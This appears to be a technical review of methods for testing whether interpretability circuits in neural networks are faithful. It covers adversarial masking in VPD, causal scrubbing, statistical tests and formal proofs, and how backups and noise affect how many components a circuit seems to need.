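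At that price, the six-part circuit would cost at most 0.09, plus a prediction error of −ln 0.895 = 0.11, for a total of 0.20. A circuit with 14 fully important subcomponents would cost 0.21 even if it predicted "her" with certainty. The best circuit under causal importance masks would therefore have at most 13 fully important subcomponents at the lower weight, still far fewer than 150. (It could include more with small importance values, which cost less, and gradient descent may not find the best circuit.)

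The weight matters more in the other direction. At a weight of 1.0, the 150-part circuit would incur a penalty of up to 25, so pruning with an adversary would probably have dropped many of its subcomponents and accepted a larger error, which would have narrowed the gap between the methods. At the low weight, most of the gap seems to come from the masks, but a ratio such as 25 to 1 can't be interpreted without knowing the settings.

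The bracket prompt allows a closer comparison. The model also predicts ">" straight after "< u", with a probability of 0.119. Bushnaq and colleagues pruned for this prediction with an adversary and a weight of 0.1, and obtained 162 subcomponents. The 14-part circuit used the same weight, so the circuits differ greatly in size even when the weights match. But they explain different predictions, and the larger one was trained for twice as many steps. Pruning for the same prediction with each kind of mask at several weights would show whether the masks cause the gap, and would take little compute.

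Another problem is that the prediction error keeps falling as the probability rises above the model's own 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues treat the near-perfect accuracy of many small circuits as a further sign that those circuits are unfaithful. However, the 150-part circuit overshoots even more than the small one, with probabilities of 1.000 under causal importance masks and 0.999 under stochastic ones, so it should be open to the same objection.

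The model gives words other than "her" a total probability of 0.414, while the 150-part circuit gives them about 0.001 under stochastic masks. Whatever those words are, this difference alone implies a KL divergence of at least 2. The whole decomposition, tested with stochastic masks on ordinary text, had a divergence of only 0.24. The 150-part circuit therefore does not satisfy mechanistic faithfulness as defined. It comes closer to satisfying a one-sided version, in which the permitted masks should not make "her" much less likely.

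The adversarial test also favours the large circuits, because the adversary used for scoring had the same settings as the one used in pruning. Pruning had adjusted the 150-part circuit to resist this attack, but not the 6-part and 14-part circuits. The small circuits' near-zero scores still show that damaging masks exist for them. The large circuit's score of 0.443 is less conclusive, because a different kind of search might find worse masks.

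A fairer test would be an attack that neither pruning method uses, such as merging the large "princess" and "prince" circuits and checking whether each prompt still produces its own pronoun. One could run the same check on the pair of six-part circuits.

Finally, the evidence comes from a few predictions in one small model, and from one decomposition of it. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated VPD with other random seeds, the closest matching subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for their output directions and 0.52 for their input directions, compared with about 0.13 for untrained subcomponents. The runs partly agree, but another decomposition could divide the same computation differently and give a circuit of a different size. It remains unclear whether a network has a single correct decomposition.

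### Enough for the output, or everything that takes part

The six subcomponents in the smaller circuit can produce "her" when everything else is absent. They are almost exactly the ones with the strongest links in the two main paths of the 150-part circuit, so the smaller circuit is a useful outline. That does not mean the other 144 do nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues make the same distinction and say that even the large circuits do not capture all the relevant computation, since an adversary can still reduce the correct pronoun's probability by about a quarter.

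They also argue that all 150 probably play some role, because pruning would otherwise have removed them. This is reasonable, but a subcomponent may play a role only under some of the permitted masks. Pruning might keep one that does very little in the intact model because it limits the damage when the adversary removes something else. The circuit may also omit subcomponents that work against "her", so the number that take part could be higher or lower than 150.

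To see which subcomponents the intact model relies on, Bushnaq and colleagues removed different layer 1 query subcomponents over a set of prompts and measured where the heads attended. Most removals changed the average attention very little, but removing one subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. This subcomponent is important on 97 per cent of tokens, spans several heads, and is the only layer 1 query subcomponent at "v" in the 158-part bracket circuit. The large circuits therefore contain at least some general-purpose machinery that the intact model relies on.

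Editing a subcomponent is another check that needs no masks. Several subcomponents in layer 2's MLP are active mainly on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output direction of one of them to strongly favour the letter "o", and the edited model became much more likely to write ":o". The edit also had some effect on other text. Fine-tuning a small addition to the same matrix on 947 examples gave a better trade-off between the intended change and side effects. The researchers chose a task that few subcomponents seemed to handle, so the edit supports their account of this subcomponent but is weak evidence about the hundreds in a typical circuit.

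### Transcoders under mismatched tests

Methods that replace parts of a network can have a similar weakness. A *transcoder* is a trained substitute for an MLP layer, with many more units than the original but only a few active at a time. When transcoders replace all four MLP layers, each can read either the original model's activations or the activations altered by the earlier replacements. A perfect copy of each layer would do about equally well in both cases.

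Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders in each condition, using KL divergence on the model's final output, and tested them in both. The table shows how much the replacements raised the cross-entropy. The matched results are the transcoders' best.

| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on altered activations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
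| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 |
| VPD, keeping subcomponents with importance above 0 | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders trained on altered activations had apparently learned both to imitate their own layers and to compensate for errors from earlier replacements. Without those errors, the compensation makes the model's predictions worse. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were more robust. Each raised the cross-entropy by only 0.13 to 0.19 on its own, but all four together raised it by 0.56 to 0.99.

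VPD was more stable than the transcoders, though the best transcoders outperformed it in the condition they were trained for. VPD is more stable partly because it was trained on many mixtures of masked and intact matrices, which resemble both test conditions. The result supports testing an explanation under conditions that its training did not use. VPD has not yet been tested in a condition as different from its training as the mismatched condition was from the transcoders' training.

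A transcoder can also match a network's output closely while misrepresenting the steps that produce it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies transcoders whose units can write to several later layers. In a toy network that computes logical functions in a known series of steps, these transcoders could replace the series with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers. Common penalties for using too many units encouraged this, much as a penalty on importance favours a six-part circuit. The LessWrong post on the same work adds preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

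## Tests with worst-case inputs, resampled activations and proofs

Adversarial masking varies how much of each supposedly unimportant component remains while the prompt stays fixed. Researchers can also vary the prompt, or the values that replace removed components. These tests detect different errors, so a circuit that passes one may fail another.

### Causal scrubbing

Many explanations of a circuit also describe what each component computes. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues developed a test for such descriptions in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). Each hypothesis to be tested has three parts: a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph that interprets it, and a list of which nodes in the two graphs correspond.

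Suppose a model takes three numbers. Under one hypothesis, node A represents whether the first number is above 3, node B represents whether the second is, and node D represents whether at least one of them is. Node C and the third number are irrelevant. This hypothesis permits two kinds of swap:

- **Equivalent values.** The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). While running the model on one of these inputs, a researcher can therefore use A's activation from the other.
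- **Irrelevant values.** C's activation can come from any input at all.

Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted swaps at once, working backwards from the output. At each important node, it draws a random input that agrees with the original on whatever the node is supposed to represent, then does the same for the nodes that feed into it. Different parts of the network therefore process different inputs, up to 51 in one experiment. If the hypothesis is right, the average loss should hardly change. The score is 100 per cent if the loss stays at its normal value and 0 per cent if it rises to the value obtained by shuffling the right answers.

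Redwood Research first tested a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. They hypothesised that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. When they added a description of how two of these heads get their information, the hypothesis scored 88 per cent. Describing the third head instead gave 84 per cent, and describing all three gave 72 per cent. The score fell because a more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps.

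They also tested the standard account of induction, the continuation of repeated patterns, in a two-layer model. The account recovered only 35 per cent of the performance. They raised this to 86 per cent by letting the induction heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and by adding several other pathways.

Such scores are hard to interpret. One of the method's developers later said he didn't know whether a middling score meant that an explanation was mostly correct or useless. He still considered the score the most reasonable measure available, and said poor results on it had helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability.

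### False hypotheses that pass

A high score doesn't prove that a hypothesis is true, partly because errors on different inputs can average out. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* (2023) gives an example of a model that adds up a list of numbers but always returns 2 too much. The last number is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The false hypothesis is that this number doesn't matter, so causal scrubbing replaces it at random. The error then becomes 0, 2 or 4 depending on the input, but its average is still 2.

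| Original and replacement | Share of cases | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 2 |
| +1 replaced by −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 replaced by +1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis scores 100 per cent. Squaring the errors would reveal the problem, because the average squared error would rise from 4 to 6. Comparing the scrubbed and original outputs directly would also work, since they differ in half the cases. *Practical pitfalls* recommends looking at individual inputs. But a reply to the post defends the average loss, because a direct comparison penalizes an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise in the model's output.

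Effects can also cancel within a single input, as in the cancelling pair when A adds 3t and B subtracts 3t, with t varying between prompts. If a researcher assumes both are irrelevant and they feed into the same node, causal scrubbing takes their values from the same random prompt. They still cancel, so the score stays at 2. Drawing the two values from separate prompts would reveal the mistake, because the score would become 2 + 3(t′ − t″). Redwood Research chose to draw them together because otherwise the result would depend on how finely the researcher had divided the graph.

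A hypothesis can pass for other reasons:

- It may omit components that work against the right answer. Scrambling them improves the output, which can hide the loss of a helpful component.
- It may ignore a correlation between two sources of error. If both always equal e, their sum has four times the variance of e. If causal scrubbing draws them separately, the sum has only twice the variance, so the scrubbed model can perform better than it should.
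- It may be too vague. "This part sorts a list" passes whichever sorting algorithm the network uses. In the extreme case, a hypothesis under which every detail matters permits no swaps and therefore passes automatically.
- It may confuse two features that always occur together in the data.

In a comment on *Practical pitfalls*, one of the developers of causal scrubbing proposes choosing the permitted swaps that make the hypothesis look worst. In the sum example, always inserting +1 would raise the average error from 2 to 3. This is the same idea as choosing masks adversarially, applied to swaps. It would not help with a vague hypothesis, because the swaps that might expose it are not permitted.

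### Ordinary prompts that break published circuits

The average can also hide prompts on which a circuit fails badly. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for such prompts using three published circuits: the ones for the name task, for parameter names in docstrings and for the end year of a war. They kept each circuit fixed and replaced the edges outside it with values from another prompt. For each pair of prompts they measured

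KL divergence from M(x) to C(x, x̃)

where M(x) is the model's prediction on prompt x, and C(x, x̃) is the circuit's prediction when the other edges take their values from prompt x̃.

The test paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts, giving a million pairs per task. In the name task, the replacement could mention a different place and object. A second version of the test used matched pairs, in which the place and object stayed the same, as in the original circuit research.

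| Circuit | Any pair: mean | Any pair: largest | Matched: mean | Matched: 99th percentile | Matched: largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| End year | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the model were certain of a word, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of 0.55, and a divergence of 8.83 would mean a probability of about 1 in 6,800.

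The prompts that cause these failures look ordinary. After "Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the model predicts "Tiffany". With values from a prompt about Samuel, Adam and Daniel, the circuit's top prediction is "them", and "Tiffany" isn't in its top three. In a matched example, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model correctly predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob". In all ten worst matched examples listed for this task, the circuit repeats the giver's name.

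Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the circuit did especially badly on prompts with "kiss" or "necklace", and suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit may become active in romantic contexts. This is speculative, since four of the ten worst unmatched pairs involve a basketball. Gender could also be involved, because in all ten pairs the right answer is a woman's name and the replacement prompt has only men's names.

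Seven of the ten worst unmatched docstring pairs share one replacement prompt, which has a parameter called "file". The circuit usually predicts "file" even though it doesn't appear in the original prompt. This may show that the circuit lacks something, but it may also be spoofing, where the replacement values insert a wrong answer. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the unrestricted pairs in the name task on the grounds that the published explanation doesn't depend on the place or the object. That is a fair test of the explanation. Still, matching the prompts reduces the average divergence almost ninefold, so most of the average failure comes from the replacement values. (Miller and colleagues also found that scores for these circuits depend heavily on the ablation method.)

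The end-year circuit did much better, making the same top prediction as the model even on its ten worst unmatched pairs. In most of these pairs, the starting year is late in the century, such as 1694, and leaves few valid answers, while the replacement year ends in 01 and allows nearly any answer.

The largest value in a sample is not a true worst case, because the search covers only prompts from a few templates and doesn't optimize them. It can, however, put a limit on how often large failures occur. If a researcher sorts n independent results and takes the one at rank (p + ε)n, rounded up, the probability that it is at least as large as the true p-th percentile is

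F((p + ε)n − 1; n, p)

where F is the cumulative binomial distribution. For instance, with 1,049 independent pairs, the result 99.5 per cent of the way up the list is an upper limit on the true 99th percentile with 95 per cent confidence. This says nothing about the worst 1 per cent.

### Statistical tests against the model and random circuits

A faithfulness score is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore designed three strict tests:

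- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to outscore each other. The test allows the circuit to win between 40 and 60 per cent of the time.
- **Independence.** After removing the circuit, the remaining network's scores should have no statistical relation to the intact model's scores. Any relation suggests that information about the task remains outside the circuit.
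- **Minimality.** Removing an edge should matter more than removing an edge that the researchers have just added at random. They add random paths to the circuit to find out how much an irrelevant edge typically matters.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two circuits in transformers compiled from known programs and four circuits that researchers had found in trained models. The compiled circuits behaved as expected. Of the other four, the induction circuit passed independence and minimality, the docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the circuits for the name task and the end year failed all three tests. They could remove about 20 per cent of the edges from the name-task circuit and about half from the end-year circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

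The equivalence test counts how often a circuit outscores the model, not by how much. A circuit that always scores 0.01 below the model therefore fails, while one that scores 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss one.

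They also compared the circuits with random ones, which is an easier test. The circuits for the name and end-year tasks were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30 per cent of the edges. These circuits are therefore much better than chance, even though they fail the strict tests.

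Removing the circuit was less informative. On the name and end-year tasks, replacing all the model's edges with values from matched prompts did less damage than replacing only the circuit's edges. This did not happen when the replacement values were zeros. A large drop after removing a circuit may therefore partly reflect a conflict between the replacement values and the intact ones.

### Proofs over a continuous range

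Testing more prompts can't rule out a failure on an untested one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit stays close to the model over a continuous range of inputs. They define two guarantees.

A circuit C is *input-robust* if

‖f_C(z | rest = α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within ε of the chosen inputs

Here f_G is the whole network and f_C is the circuit. The fixed values α replace everything outside the circuit, and δ is the largest permitted difference in output. For an image, z could be any version whose pixels differ from the original by at most ε.

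A circuit is *patching-robust* if the same limit holds when the chosen inputs stay fixed and the replacement values α take any values the network would produce on some input z in the range.

To prove input-robustness, Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full network and give both the same input. A program called a verifier then calculates limits on the difference between their outputs for the entire input range at once. For example, if the network computes 2x and the circuit computes 1.9x, the difference is 0.1x, which can't exceed 0.1 for any x from 0 to 1. Real networks need looser approximations, so the verifier may fail to prove a true limit. To prove patching-robustness, they give z to the full network and the original input to the circuit, and take the activations outside the circuit from the full network.

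The search removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the verifier can still prove the guarantee. Hadad and colleagues used small image classifiers to compare this search with one that checked only sampled inputs. The components were neurons for MNIST and filters for the other three image datasets.

| Images | Average circuit size: sampled, proved | Sampled circuits that were robust | Time with proofs |
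|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5, 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6, 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9, 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 5.8, 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the circuits found with proofs were robust, and only slightly larger than those found by sampling. The sampled search took less than a second per circuit, and the search with proofs took about 2,000 to 18,000 times as long. For patching-robustness, 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits found with zeros or means met the guarantee. Searching with proofs took 3 to 90 minutes and found circuits of similar size, the largest averaging 66 filters. Current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models, so these guarantees are not yet available for the language models in most circuit research.

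Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four kinds of minimality. A circuit is *quasi-minimal* if at least one component is indispensable, *locally minimal* if no single component can be removed, *subset-minimal* if no component or group of components can be removed, and *cardinally minimal* if no smaller circuit works.

Their example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It combines six components with XOR, which returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

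- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = 0

The output is always x₂. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal, but v₂ and v₃ cancel and can be removed together. The circuit {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal, while {v₁} is cardinally minimal. These last two circuits share no components, yet both are correct on every input. Even a proof that a circuit is correct on all inputs therefore doesn't show which components the network uses. Neither circuit is mechanistically faithful, since adding v₃ to either one gives the wrong output whenever x₁ is 1.

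The search always finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never makes a valid circuit invalid, a property called *monotonicity*. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds if a circuit has to meet both guarantees, if the range for the replacement values includes the range for the inputs, and if any mixture of activations from two inputs could also come from a single input. The last condition is strict and fails even for the version of the cancelling pair with 3t and −3t, because one value of t determines both contributions. Without that condition, a circuit lacking both A and B can meet both guarantees, but adding A alone would make it invalid.

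### Why passing one test doesn't imply passing another

A published circuit can do well on one test and poorly on another. The end-year circuit came closest to its model on difficult prompts but failed all three strict statistical tests. The docstring circuit passed the minimality test, but its predictions were sometimes far from the model's.

The 3t version of the cancelling pair shows why the results diverge. If a circuit leaves out both A and B, searching for bad inputs can't expose the omission, because removing both together is harmless on every input. Adversarial masks can expose it by removing only one of them.

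Suppose the circuit leaves out a component that adds 5 when the prompt mentions a necklace and 0 otherwise. On a prompt about a basketball, masking the component has no effect, so an adversary can't use it to reveal the omission. Testing a prompt about a necklace would reveal it, and so would inserting the value the component takes on that prompt.

If a component adds the same amount on every prompt, an explanation that leaves it out will pass any test that resamples the component's value, but fail a test that sets its mask to 0.

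| Test | What varies | What stays fixed | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive masking | Only the prompts in the sample | One mask for each component | A circuit that can't produce the output alone |
| Adversarial masks | How much of each unimportant component remains | The prompt and the limits on the masks | Components whose effects cancel; rival pathways the circuit doesn't suppress |
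| Worst-case inputs | The prompt and the source of replacement values | The circuit, with everything else replaced | Components that matter only on some prompts |
| Causal scrubbing | Activations, swapped wherever the hypothesis permits | The hypothesis and the set of prompts | A wrong account of what a component represents |
| Statistical tests | The prompts, removed edges and random circuits used for comparison | The circuit and the ablation method | Unneeded edges; task information left outside the circuit; faithfulness no better than chance |
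| Proof of input-robustness | Every input within a range | The replacement values | Small changes to the input that break the circuit |
| Proof of patching-robustness | All replacement values that inputs in a range can produce | The inputs to the circuit | Dependence on a particular replacement value |

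## How strict the adversary should be, and what it still misses

An adversary that could search every permitted combination of removals would make far too many components look important. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore restrict it, though they aren't sure how much they should. Even an unrestricted adversary would miss backups, because removing a backup does no harm while the main component is in place.

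### Adding up noise

A network can hold more circuits than it has neurons by letting the circuits overlap, and it uses only a few of them on any one input. The idle circuits still add a little interference to the output, but most of it cancels because it is uncorrelated across circuits.

Suppose 10,000 idle circuits each add either +0.01 or −0.01 to a score, at random. The total is typically about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 in size. An adversary can remove the 5,000 or so circuits that subtract and keep the 5,000 or so that add, which brings the total to about 5,000 × 0.01 = 50. (The numbers are only an illustration, since Bushnaq and colleagues describe the problem in words.)

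| Treatment of the idle circuits | Typical change in the score |
|---|---|
| Remove them all | 1 |
| Draw each mask at random from 0 to 1 | 0.6 |
| Let an adversary choose the masks | 50 |

To keep the worst case within 1, a decomposition would have to mark about 9,800 of the 10,000 circuits as important, leaving the adversary at most 100 that add and 100 that subtract. Yet the network isn't really using any of the 10,000 on this input.

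The problem gets worse as networks grow, because the ordinary noise grows with the square root of the number of circuits, while the adversary's total grows in proportion to the number of circuits. If a million circuits each add or subtract 0.001, the noise is about 1, but an adversary can reach 500.

### One choice of masks for a whole batch

Making the adversary use the same choice for many inputs fixes this. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate VPD, they give each subcomponent a single value of r for the whole batch, where r sets how much of the removable part stays. In the noise example, a circuit that adds 0.01 on one input may subtract 0.01 on the next. If these signs are independent, the best single choice for 100 inputs raises the score by only about 4 on average, and the best for 10,000 inputs raises it by about 0.4.

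Real flaws don't average out like this. In the cancelling pair, keeping A and removing B raises the score by 3 on every input, however large the batch. The adversary can also expose the version in which A adds 3t and B subtracts 3t, because KL divergence increases whether the score rises or falls.

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the restriction by how people would use a decomposition. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove one set of subcomponents and then run the edited model on all kinds of text. That set is very unlikely to match the noise on a passage about something else. If it did, the edit would fail only on that passage, whereas a systematic flaw could spoil it on a lot of text.

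Ideally the adversary would make one choice for the whole dataset, but that would take too much computation during training, so training uses values of r that persist from one batch to the next. But when passages share the same values, a flaw that affects one passage in a thousand adds little to the average, so the search is likely to miss it.

When a researcher prunes for a single prompt, sharing has no effect, so the adversary controls only the subcomponents that the importance network marks as relevant to that prompt. In the noise example, an adversary that controls 200 of the 10,000 circuits can add only about 1 to the score.

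This is a reasonable substitute, but the adversary can still add up noise among the subcomponents it controls. Some of the 150 subcomponents in the "princess" circuit may be there only to limit this noise. Pruning for many similar prompts at once, with the same masks for all of them, could test this. Most circuit studies already use many prompts from one template, so they could easily adopt this method.

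### VPD under longer attacks

Bushnaq and colleagues gave the adversary more steps to test how far their decomposition holds up. They used 128 passages of 512 tokens, and each subcomponent had a single value of r shared across the batch.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

With random masks, the divergence was only 0.24. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model does far worse than this uniform model, which means it is giving high probability to the wrong tokens.

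The adversary did all this without changing any subcomponent with an importance of 1. The label "unimportant" therefore holds up under random removal and fairly well under a short search, but it fails under some combinations of removals, and mechanistic faithfulness requires it to hold under all of them.

Independent noise probably can't explain damage on this scale, because the same masks had to work on 128 passages. But noise in a real model may not be independent. Thousands of subcomponents might each push the output slightly in the same direction on most tokens, and an adversary could combine those effects. Applying the masks found on one batch to a fresh batch would help settle this. If most of the damage disappeared, the adversary must have fitted its choices to the first batch.

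Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much greater robustness is possible, partly because their search method is fairly primitive. Training with a better search should produce a more robust decomposition, but the same search would also find more damage in the current decomposition.

### Robust enough for what?

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness an explanation needs. As a practical standard, they suggest considering which removals someone would actually make when studying or editing the model, and on which text. Damaging removals may not matter if they are unlikely to be among these.

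They concede that the idle circuits are somewhat involved in the output, but only in extremely rare cases. In the noise example, if a coin toss decides whether to keep each circuit, the chance that the total reaches even 10 is below 1 in 10^80. They think leaving the idle circuits out is usually worth the loss of strict faithfulness, because the description is much shorter and almost always right.

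This seems sensible for editing, where the researcher knows what will be removed. It is less suitable for claiming that a circuit contains everything the model uses, since that claim also covers combinations nobody has thought of trying.

A circuit's size means little unless the strength of the attack is reported with it. The "princess" circuit has 150 subcomponents under a four-step attack at one particular penalty on importance, and a longer attack might well require more subcomponents.

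### Why an adversary misses backups

In the backup pair, the score is 4 × max(c, d). Suppose C has an importance of 1 and D an importance of 0. C's mask then has to stay at 1, so the score is 4 × max(1, d) = 4 whatever the adversary does to D, and a longer search won't find a damaging combination. Marking both components as important would only add to the penalty, so training should label one of them unimportant, just as with random masks.

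This follows from the definition, not from an experiment. Bushnaq and colleagues report no test of VPD on a known backup pair, and there doesn't seem to be one elsewhere. The closest evidence comes from Vigouroux and Sharkey's toy network with two interchangeable attention layers, where the gaps in the decomposition fit the prediction. A direct test would be to decompose a network with a known backup pair several times, from different random starting points, and check whether some runs keep C and others keep D.

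D may instead be idle unless C is missing, as GPT-2's backup heads mostly are. If D takes over completely, keeping only D also gives a score of 4, whatever the value of C's mask. VPD could then label D important and C unimportant, even though C produced the score in the original network. Partial backups should cause less trouble. If the score is 4 × max(c, 0.9d), the adversary can lower it to 3.6 when only D is kept but cannot change it when only C is kept, so training should favor C.

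The backup pair also doesn't fit Bushnaq and colleagues' description of an importance of 1. They say that ablating such a subcomponent should always affect the output, which isn't true of C or D.

So an adversary protects against cancellation but not redundancy. The smallest set that survives an adversary contains every edge of each AND gate and ADDER gate but only one edge of each OR gate, as does the smallest faithful circuit in the proofs by Chen and colleagues.

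How much this leaves out depends on how common such parts are. In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges leading to the same receiver, repeating this 30 times for each receiver. Removing a single edge from an OR gate had little effect, as expected. With ACDC, they found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, so about a third of the edges had a substitute. Learned masks gave a much larger share of ADDER edges, and ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than the others. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller points to other signs of redundancy. For example, researchers can often prune a trained model without much loss.

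Omitting D does no harm if the aim is to reproduce the output, and it doesn't stop explanations from merging. But it misleads someone who wants to change the network. Given a circuit that contains only C, they would expect deleting C to bring the score down to 0, but the score will stay at 4. The completeness test of Wang and colleagues measures this gap, so a circuit can satisfy mechanistic faithfulness and fail their test badly.

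### Testing pieces separately or in groups

VPD masks each subcomponent of a mechanism separately, which is stricter than masking the whole mechanism at once. If A and B in the cancelling pair were two pieces of one mechanism, masking the whole mechanism would apply the same mask m to both, and the score would be 2 + 3m − 3m = 2 for any m. The mechanism would count as unimportant, although VPD would mark both of its pieces as important.

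Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents only after training, and they say it is unclear whether the extra strictness causes problems in practice. They suggest that later methods could group subcomponents during training and mask each group as a unit, which might give shorter descriptions.

Grouping can bring back the fault that the adversary was meant to fix. If a method can group components without restriction, it can put everything outside the circuit into one group, and removing that group is naive masking. The grouping therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on the masks. VPD groups subcomponents that tend to be important on the same tokens. This is a reasonable start, but it can't group a query subcomponent with a key subcomponent that works with it from a different token.

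### Degrees of influence

When Bushnaq and colleagues introduced SPD, they wrote that the distinction between important and unimportant subcomponents is not binary. They now say that in practice, VPD's importance network sorts them in a largely binary way.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose that removing a component changes the score by e, and training minimizes the squared error under the worst mask plus a penalty of 0.03 × g, where g is the importance. The total is e²(1 − g)² + 0.03g, which gives these values:

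| Change in the score when the component is removed | Best importance value |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.940 |
| 1 | 0.985 |
| 10 | 1.000 |

Importance rises from 0 to 0.94 as the effect grows from 0.1 to 0.5, then hardly changes as the effect grows another twentyfold. It therefore shows whether a component's effect passes a threshold, but not how large that effect is. By the end of training, VPD's actual penalty favours extreme values even more than the penalty used here.

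Influence in real models can be much more gradual. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three small language models questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with ones recorded on a simpler question, such as who the main character is. This often changed the answer, for example from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

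On the *Lion King* question, the effect grew smoothly as more neurons were replaced. Qwen3-1.7B changed its answer after as few as 4 replacements, Llama-3.2-1B after 8 and Gemma-3-1B after 7. For some of the questions where replacing all 12 neurons changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. This was true of 3 of 10 such questions for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma.

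This is some of the best recent evidence that a set of decisive neurons need not be unique, but these subsets aren't backups in the sense used above. Disturbing one component of the backup pair has no effect, whereas disturbing either subset here was enough to change the answer. A narrow lead for the right answer may explain this. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 where it led by more. (Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing the results for one model.) Whether a neuron counts as decisive therefore depends partly on the size of the right answer's lead.

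Bushnaq and colleagues propose replacing the single importance value with a cut-off that depends on how much detail the researcher wants. A short description would include only the most influential subcomponents, and longer ones would add the rest in order of influence until they recovered the whole model's performance. This would address both the noise and the threshold, but not backups.

### Three meanings of "having a role"

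Much of the disagreement about how many components take part comes from what people mean by having a role. There are at least three views:

- **Needed in the intact model.** Removing the component alone changes the output.
- **Needed under some ablation.** Removing the component changes the output once some other components have gone.
- **Any influence at all.** Changing the component alters the output in some setting, by however little.

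Theories of causation contain a similar split. If two people throw stones at a window and either stone would have broken it, the *but-for* test counts neither throw as a cause, because the window would have broken without it. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory can count both as causes because it also considers what would have happened in altered circumstances. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) favors this answer in a parallel case, where two people poison the same man. Counting a component as needed if the network needs it under at least one ablation is a similar idea.

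The table shows the three views applied to small examples, along with the smallest set that an unrestricted adversary can't break. Changes of 1 or less in the score count only in the column for any influence.

| Network | Needed in the intact model | Needed under some ablation | Any influence | Smallest set that survives an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling pair | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Backup pair | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
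| Any two of three | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 10,000 idle circuits | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | About 9,800 |

The adversarial count matches all three views on the cancelling pair but none of them on the other networks. It measures how few components one must hold in place to keep the output safe. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show how many components have a role.

These counts also depend on how a component is removed. In another experiment, Yavuz found that on questions about capital cities, zeroing 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B reduced the model's lead for the right answer by 27 per cent. Replacing the same neurons' activations with values from other questions had almost no effect, because those activations hardly varied between questions. VPD's masks shrink contributions towards zero, so VPD would tend to count components like these even if they carry nothing specific to the question.

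A count also doesn't identify which components are in the set. For the backup pair, C alone and D alone are equally good answers. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues found the same ambiguity in small networks trained on toy tasks, where several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour with no error. Yavuz also cites a 2026 study that found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, each sparse and faithful.

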